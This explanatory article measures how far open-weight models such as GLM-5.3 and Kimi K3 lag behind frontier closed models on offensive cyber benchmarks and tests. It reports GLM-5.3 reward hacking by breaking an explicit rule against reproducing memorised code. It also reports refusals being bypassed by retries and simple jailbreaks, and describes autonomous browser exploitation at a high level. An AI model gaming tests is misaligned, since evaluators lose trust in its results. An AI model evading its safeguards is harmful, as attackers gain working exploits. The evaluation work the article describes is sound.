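People arguing about Mythos Preview had cyber scores to compare, but the Chinese developer Z.ai published none when it released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could test the model, though CAISI's results did not come out until three weeks later. In the meantime, outsiders could estimate the model's attack capability by dating it, which means finding an older model that it matches and treating the two as equals. The new model's lag is the number of months between the two release dates.

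Suppose GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Its lag is then four months, and a security team can assume that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets roughly the full capability of Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

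The shortcut assumes that models that perform equally well on some tasks will do so on others. It is also coarse, because a new model can only be compared with existing ones. A model slightly weaker than Opus 4.6 may be a better match for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which would add two or three months to the estimated lag.

### From a coding claim to a cyber estimate

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use a similar number of tokens. Programming and hacking both require a model to read unfamiliar code, run tools and work out why something failed, so a reader might reasonably have assumed that GLM-5.2's cyber capability was at the same level.

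CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capability lower, near that of Opus 4.6. An estimate based on the coding claim would therefore have erred on the side of caution by overstating that capability. CAISI used ExploitBench and its own CTF Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI's ExploitBench score is the share of the benchmark's capability steps that a model reaches across all 41 flaws, so partial progress counts.

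| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The standard errors are about one point on ExploitBench and three on CTF Archive, so GLM-5.2 is clearly behind Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench and probably behind it on CTF Archive. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CTF Archive in CAISI's May evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is seven points more than GLM-5.2, even though Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 have similar combined cyber scores, which also include older benchmarks such as Cybench.

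The coding claim did not hold up even for coding when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks it could not have seen in training. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Dating GLM-5.2 by this more accurate coding score would have placed it well before Opus 4.6 and underestimated its attack capability. The estimate based on Z.ai's claim erred on the side of caution, overestimating attack capability, because the claim overstated the model's coding ability.

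CAISI's measure of general capability would also have led readers to overestimate GLM-5.2's cyber lag, though by less. It puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a general lag of about six months, compared with a cyber lag of about four.

A developer's choice of benchmarks can shift the estimated lag even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

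Some commentators overestimated the open models in the weeks before the tests. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote on 26 June that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. CAISI's ExploitBench scores, 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview, are hard to reconcile with that claim. The nonprofit SaferAI also found a gap, but put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

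### What CAISI's points mean

CAISI's version of the item response model works on individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. It reports ability in points, and 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1, and one that solves it 80% of the time has odds of 4. For a gap of d points between two models, the rule is:

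stronger model's odds = weaker model's odds × 10^(d/400)

A gap of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which CAISI rounds to 3. The effect on the success rate depends on where the weaker model starts:

| Weaker model's success rate | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

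The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That is nearly right for tasks the weaker model almost never solves, but it can't be right for a task it solves half the time.

In May, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on its general scale, which covers five subjects including cyber. At those scores, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a typical task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times. Each score has a 95% interval of almost 30 points either way, which is small compared with these gaps.

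A gap in benchmark points does not convert into months at a fixed rate, because the best models improve faster in some periods than in others. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its general index, or four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are separated by about the same number of points, but were released about eight months apart. If closed models are improving quickly, a large gap in ability may amount to only a few months.

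#### Filling in missing scores

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF Archive tasks and used the item response model to estimate its score on the full set, 32%, a method called imputation. The item response model already has a difficulty for each task from other AI models' results, so V4 Pro's results on the tasks it attempted are enough to estimate its ability. That estimate gives a predicted chance of success on each remaining task.

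In an invented example, a benchmark has 50 easy tasks at 600 points of difficulty and 50 hard ones at 1,000. A tester runs only the easy half, and the model solves 76% of it. Its odds of solving an easy task are about 3.16 to 1, which puts its ability 200 points above those tasks, at 800. The hard tasks are 200 points above the model's ability, so it should solve 24% of them, and its imputed score for the whole benchmark is 50%. This is a better estimate than 76%, which reflects only the easy half.

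But the 24% comes from other models' results. It will overstate the new model's ability if that model is unusually bad at hard tasks, perhaps because it loses track during long attempts, and understate it if the model is unusually good at them. CAISI does not say how many tasks V4 Pro attempted or give a margin of error for the 32%. CTF Archive was also the only cyber benchmark in the May evaluation, so the evidence on V4 Pro's hacking ability came from part of one benchmark.

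### One model with two lags

In July, AISI published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. It gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years of experience, 19 for people with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

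At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, so a small token budget does not explain these results.

On the cyber range "The Last Ones", both models lagged further behind. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts its lag at almost seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier even at its release.

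| Model | Basis of comparison | Closest older model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
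| V4 Pro | CAISI, general capability | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, cyber range | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and keep working on such a long task. The difference matters to a defender because a human operator or a better harness could help with planning more easily than supply a missing skill.

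AISI considers the range result weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges, though results on its other ranges were broadly consistent. It says its setup probably understates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort at elicitation for them. The true lags may therefore be a little shorter. For GLM-5.2, the four-month figure is more relevant to a defender worried about small, well-defined jobs such as turning one bug into an exploit, while the seven-month figure is more relevant to unattended attacks on whole networks.

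#### What "equal" leaves out

A model that matches an older one in skill may be far cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, the average cost was $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help on tasks the model solves some of the time, but they are of little use on tasks where it always gets stuck in the same place.

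The savings look smaller next to a cheap American model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar general ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

Safeguards also differ. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. Anyone who downloads either model can also remove its refusal training, so attackers can use nearly all of its capability. Opus 4.6 is therefore a fair guide to what GLM-5.2 can do, but what an attacker can get from Opus 4.6 as Anthropic sells it, with filters and monitoring, understates what they can get from GLM-5.2.

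The lag is also tempting as a forecasting tool. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so the 4 to 7 months of 2026 looked like a narrowing gap. If one adds 4 to 7 months to April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, open models should have reached their level between August and November. AISI warns against this step. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched models from before the April jump, and that is no evidence that open developers could repeat the jump on the same schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes the same point about Mythos and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. (In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, for GLM-5.3.)

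### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. The next day, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on an index of general ability. Anyone who used general ability to estimate how far Kimi K3 lagged would therefore have expected it to be about as good at hacking as those two models. On 22 July, Epoch AI wrote that it had no good cyber results for Kimi K3 yet and that the model was "likely somewhat more capable" than GLM-5.2.

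The joint British and American test came out on 23 July. It confirmed Epoch AI's guess and showed that Kimi K3 was still a long way behind the best American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

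Kimi K3 also took over the whole range in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI drew the same conclusion from this as AISI had drawn about Mythos Preview in April, but Kimi K3's weights were due to be public within days.

All of these results date from 23 July, and none come from a later test of the downloaded model. The institutes updated their page on 12 August, after Moonshot had released the weights. They didn't list the changes, but the main findings stayed the same. The Decoder's report from the week of the first version already included every number in the table and the single takeover. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the same ExploitBench scores on 24 July.

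#### How far behind?

The size of the gap depends on which models are in the comparison group, and the institutes did not name them. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5, so the group's 76% average must come from stronger models or a different setup. Kimi K3's 32% is only six points below the 38% that CAISI reported for Opus 4.8, but scores from the two reports may not be comparable. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between them, which is more than chance would usually explain, and the institutes give no reason.

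Kimi K3's zero for arbitrary code execution puts it below the newest American models but doesn't show how far below. In May, every model tested except Mythos Preview had also scored zero in the standard harness. Like a saturated test, one that is too hard for most models can't separate them.

The wide interval around Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate accounts for the small number of tasks in ExploitBench, the only benchmark behind it. It does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking, because ExploitBench tests only 41 flaws in one browser engine. "The Last Ones" requires quite different skills, which TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists as credential theft, lateral movement, reverse engineering and tampering with the system that builds a company's software.

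A model without a single complete exploit on ExploitBench could still take over a network, because an intruder who finds a password left in a configuration file does not need to break the Chrome browser. Someone who had seen only the ExploitBench results might therefore have underestimated what such a model could do.

Kimi K3's estimated lag on the range depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which puts it five months behind. But Opus 4.6 had never completed the range. The first models to do so were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, so the lag measured by completion is three months. Kimi K3's runs were also uneven. If one run reached step 32 and the mean was 17, the other nine averaged about 15.

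Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would have a 35% chance of producing no takeover, and the institutes would then have reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the range. At that rate, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, but in a real company each failure might alert the defenders.

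#### Why the general scores misled

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's strong general scores and weaker cyber scores may both come from distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a model trained on its models' answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploitation.

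If this is right, general benchmarks will tend to overstate the attack capability of distilled models, so lag estimates based on those benchmarks will err on the side of caution. But nobody has tested the explanation. The joint assessment shows only that American models with their filters off are better at hacking, which would also be true if Moonshot had never used Claude's outputs. Kimi K3 might also have done better with more careful elicitation. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than in general capability, so the pattern does not hold for Chinese open-weight models as a group.

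AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public, but by late November its blog listed no such test. AISI's narrow tasks would have covered many of the skills that ExploitBench leaves out.

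## GLM-5.3: the developer's scores, then four outside assessments

Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, but when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it included results on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners got early access, but most other people had to judge the model from Z.ai's own scores.

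According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use the same base model, and every improvement comes from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to carry out tasks. Yet the number of exploits on ExploitGym more than tripled, from 39 for GLM-5.2 to 130 for GLM-5.3. Anyone who assumed that the two models had similar attack capabilities because they shared a base would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3.

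Z.ai calls the new skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Practice on tasks that resemble a benchmark can raise the score more than it raises the underlying skill, though nobody has shown that Z.ai's practice tasks resembled these benchmarks.

### Z.ai's scores and how it got them

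Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with other open models and with the best American ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ExploitGym rows show the number of working exploits.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
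| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" but does not explain the fallback. Some press reports attributed the same scores to Claude Mythos 5. If "fallback" means another model answered some requests, the column may not show Fable 5's full capability.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, at the highest reasoning setting. It gave the model no web tools and blocked all but a few sites needed for installing basic software. On CyberGym, the model had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and no time limit. Z.ai also removed the code's version history, which could have revealed the fix. On ExploitBench, Z.ai ran three revisions of each task and credited the model with every step it reached in any of them. On ExploitGym, the model had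 one attempt at each of 869 tasks, fewer than the original 898.

For the ExploitGym time limits, Z.ai calculated how long each model spent writing from standard speeds, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, instead of using clock time. Ignoring the time that tools take to run, six hours allow GLM-5.3 about 2.5 million tokens and Kimi K3 about 860,000. Giving both models the same number of hours is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could achieve overnight, since a faster model gets more done, but less reasonable for comparing skill. GLM-5.3 can write about as much in two hours as Kimi K3 can in six, and with those limits it leads by 105 exploits to 70, compared with 130 to 70 when both have six hours.

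The test conditions for the American models are less clear. Z.ai describes its ExploitGym set-up only for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a third Chinese model, and its ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 round to the 24% and 32% that the British and American institutes had published in July, so it either reproduced those results or copied them.

### One table, opposite conclusions

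GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 70% of Fable 5's score on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, it produced about half as many exploits as Fable 5 and fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its CyberGym result alone would have suggested that it had overtaken the best American models.

The CyberGym lead means very little, because it is about 11 tasks out of 1,507 and chance alone could easily produce a larger one. The benchmark is also close to saturation, as GLM-5.2 shows. It was less than 7 points behind Fable 5 on CyberGym but produced less than a sixth as many exploits on ExploitGym. CyberGym therefore hides how much better the American models are at exploitation, so using it to rank GLM-5.3 against them errs on the side of caution by overstating GLM-5.3's relative ability.

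The conclusion also depends on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all three benchmarks, so a comparison with that model alone would have supported the claim that open models had caught up.

Press coverage reflected these choices. Axios' headline called the model "nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI", and its report mentioned that the model led on CyberGym and trailed on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) described the vulnerability-detection scores as competitive. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* was more careful, describing Z.ai as becoming more competitive in some security-related work but not ahead of Fable 5 across the board.

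noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis from 18 August, objected to treating these scores as a measure of finding vulnerabilities at all. Both CyberGym and ExploitGym start the model off with a known flaw. When CyberGym's creators let models look for new flaws, the models caused 759 crashes, of which people checking by hand confirmed 9 as zero-days. A high CyberGym score is therefore compatible with a great deal of wasted work in a real search.

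OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August, before the weights were out. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. GLM-5.3's scores fit that description in some rows of the table but not in others.

Z.ai's table left out Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April, but outsiders could find its scores in earlier public results. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, three points more than GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had produced 157 exploits in two hours, against GLM-5.3's 105. A careful reader could have guessed in August that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine and further behind on a wider range of software. Anthropic's tests later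 supported the first half of that guess.

### CAISI and Anthropic test the model

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

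Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had also lagged by four months, but its comparison point was Opus 4.6, which came out before the April jump. AISI had warned against assuming that open developers would repeat the jump on schedule, but CAISI's estimate suggests that GLM's developer roughly did.

Anthropic's own tests followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56. Two equally skilled models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

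In May, Anthropic forecast that models at this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic's comparison is a fair guide, that forecast was too optimistic, because an open model with about the same success rate on ExploitBench came out roughly three months later.

The second benchmark, Anthropic's own, tests whether a model can hijack a program's control flow, that is, choose what the program does next. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. These successes are too few to tell whether GLM-5.3 is better or worse than Mythos Preview, and they are only moderate evidence that it is better than any one of the models that scored zero.

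#### Why 54% and 12% can both be right

Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench. This figure is average coverage, which, like CAISI's score, gives credit for partial progress. A model that reached 9 of the 16 steps on every flaw would score 56% without completing a single exploit. Anthropic counted only attempts that completed the exploit, and its count works out to 12%.

A third way of scoring is to count the flaws that a model exploits at least once. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 in May, about half, but succeeded in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's September test. The number of flaws exploited is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the success rate per attempt is more relevant to one who may get only one chance. The 50 successes Anthropic reported for GLM-5.3 could be a few flaws exploited reliably or many exploited once, so the total doesn't show how versatile the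 model is. CAISI's July report on Kimi K3 avoided some of this ambiguity by listing the number of flaws on which each model reached each milestone.

The choice of comparison model explains much of the remaining disagreement. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and found a gap of 24 points. Anthropic compared it with its own Mythos Preview, which was by then almost six months old, and found almost no gap.

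#### Sessions with researchers

Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws, a skill ExploitBench does not test. Kumari reports that in one session the model found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network device software.

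In a separate test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and combined the two into an exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

These sessions are better evidence of how GLM-5.3 performs on real software than a benchmark score is. But they are harder to interpret, because expert researchers chose the targets and guided the work. They show what the model can do for a skilled user, and a novice might get much less from it.

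#### Competing interests

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock market listing. It had a commercial reason to present an open rival as dangerous, which is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score provides some. In the debate about open weights, Z.ai had an interest in its model appearing less dangerous, yet its 54% is close to CAISI's 57% for Mythos Preview.

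Anthropic criticized GLM-5.3's safeguards more strongly. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Tom's Hardware reports that a version modified to refuse less refused only 6% of harmful requests, though running such a large model at a useful speed takes a great deal of computing power. Attackers who can pay for that computing power can use nearly all of GLM-5.3's capability.

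Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for programmers and defenders. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called it "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an intrusion in July, which supports the argument that open models help defenders. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

The two sides disagree more about access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, whereas Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only until the two-week safety evaluation ended.

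### Epoch AI's six to seven months

Epoch AI's estimate from 16 October looks less alarming than CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the Cyber ECI, at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch calculated this from benchmark results without running a new test of the model, so the estimate is not independent of those results.

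Epoch AI's estimate may differ from CAISI's four months partly because the two groups counted from different dates. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October compares "today's" best open model with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted from mid-October, that is mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. If so, CAISI and Epoch AI place GLM-5.3 at about the same level, and the lag grew only because two more months had passed.

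Counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives a different answer. Six to seven months earlier, the best closed models were around the level of Opus 4.6, which produced 15 exploits on ExploitGym in two hours, against Z.ai's figure of 105 for GLM-5.3. If Epoch AI counted this way, the two estimates really disagree, most likely because the index covers many kinds of task besides exploitation.

The time between the releases of two comparable models is how long defenders had to prepare. The time since the older closed model came out also includes the weeks in which no better open model appeared, so it keeps growing until one does.

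### Irregular's network attacks

Exploiting a browser flaw is a narrow task, and GLM-5.2 had lagged further behind at attacking a whole network than at narrow tasks. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could complete an attack with many dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results, which appeared in late October.

Irregular ran the officially released checkpoint on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built new connections through the network and coordinated work across several machines. It also operated remote desktops and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

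The best closed models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result, 12 out of 12. Irregular obtained these results in separate tests with different scenarios, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but part of it could come from differences in scenario difficulty or number of attempts.

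Irregular saw a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at the start of that progression, it was about eight months behind closed models on these attacks, twice CAISI's figure. Someone who had seen only the near-tie with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench would probably have overestimated what GLM-5.3 could do alone inside a company's network.

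GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, but Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. Both findings can be true if the requests differed, as they did in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. A refusal rate measured on openly harmful questions would then overstate how often the model refuses requests that look like ordinary security work.

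### When a model remembers the code

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Irregular then used an AI agent to help review transcripts of successful runs. In about 80% of the runs examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to its answer.

A model may find a planted vulnerability from memory if it saw the original code in training. Suppose a tester takes a popular library and deletes the line that checks the length of an input. A model that remembers the original file can compare the two versions and notice the missing line without having to understand the code. The tester would record a discovered vulnerability, although the model might not have found it by analysing the code.

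The 80% includes runs in which the recalled code gave the model an early clue and runs in which it supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so it doesn't measure how many successes memory alone explains. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and recalled code contributes to 40 of those successes. Without memory, the score would be 10% if all 40 depended on the recalled code, but still 50% if the code only confirmed conclusions the model had already reached. The review does not show where GLM-5.3 falls between these extremes.

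An inflated score of this kind overstates how well the model would find unknown flaws, so it errs on the side of caution. In a real search for zero-days, the flaw is usually in the version the model remembers, so the model has no clean original to compare it with. Memory helps even less with a company's private code. Remembering popular libraries still helps an attacker who needs to know how they work, and it could help a defender detect tampering.

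For its CyberGym test, Z.ai removed the version history and blocked most websites. This stops a model from looking up the answer, but not from using what it learned in training. CyberGym uses publicly known flaws in open-source projects, so the repaired code may well have been in the training data. Nobody has measured how much this adds to GLM-5.3's score of 84.5%. ExploitBench is less exposed to this form of contamination because it gives every model the patch, though a model could still reproduce a published exploit from its training data.

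Irregular had seen closed models use recalled code too, so contamination doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over its American rivals. But models that have memorised more of the code in the test have an advantage, which makes small score differences even less reliable for ranking models.

In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule that the test depends on. Pogorelec's headline about cheating fits these tests, but not the runs behind the 80% figure, where no rule prohibited using memory. To measure discovery properly, testers would need code that the models have never seen.

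### The Firefox test

In early November, Epoch AI published a direct test of GLM-5.3 on real browsers. The test concerned the patch gap, the period when attackers can study a published fix that users have not yet received.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Epoch AI told the model which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version. The model had to recognise which changes fixed security flaws, choose the useful ones and build a complete attack. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, after 12 to 48 hours on each. The resulting web pages could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human input.

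The model needed more than the fixes supplied. To escape from the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages, it used a previously unpublished vulnerability, which it rediscovered for each version. After learning of the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Memory of a published fix can't explain this result, so the result is much stronger evidence of real discovery than a score on inserted flaws.

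It also shows that the lag in months is a poor guide to what a model can do against a particular target. A defender who heard that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, or that it had failed 10 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, would have had little reason to expect it to break into six consecutive versions of a major browser.

The same method failed on Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch for it, and a complete attack on the browser also has to get past further layers of defence. Its results are therefore weak grounds for expecting Chrome to be the easier target. Epoch AI thinks better prompting or a stronger model could change the result.

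## Claude Opus 4.7: when the public version refuses the test

Epoch AI could run GLM-5.3 against Firefox for days at a time because Z.ai had published the model's weights. A tester with an ordinary account on a closed model may be unable to finish even one benchmark. In 2026, SaferAI gave offensive tasks to GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 through their public interfaces. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish CyberGym, the cyber benchmark.

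According to the personal blog jcmunera, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, ten points below Mythos Preview but well above GPT-5.4's 66.3%. The refusals therefore don't show that the model lacked the skill. They also complicate SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7. SaferAI had no complete CyberGym run of its own for Opus 4.7, so the cyber half of that comparison must rest on other evidence, such as partial results or other people's scores.

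### What the model can do and what a user can get

SaferAI's result is a reasonable measure of available capability, at least for a stranger with an ordinary account and prompts like SaferAI's. It probably understates the model's full capability, as GPT-5.5's zero on ExploitGym does for that model. The difference matters to a government worried that someone will steal the model's weights, or to a company whose competitors have approved access with fewer filters.

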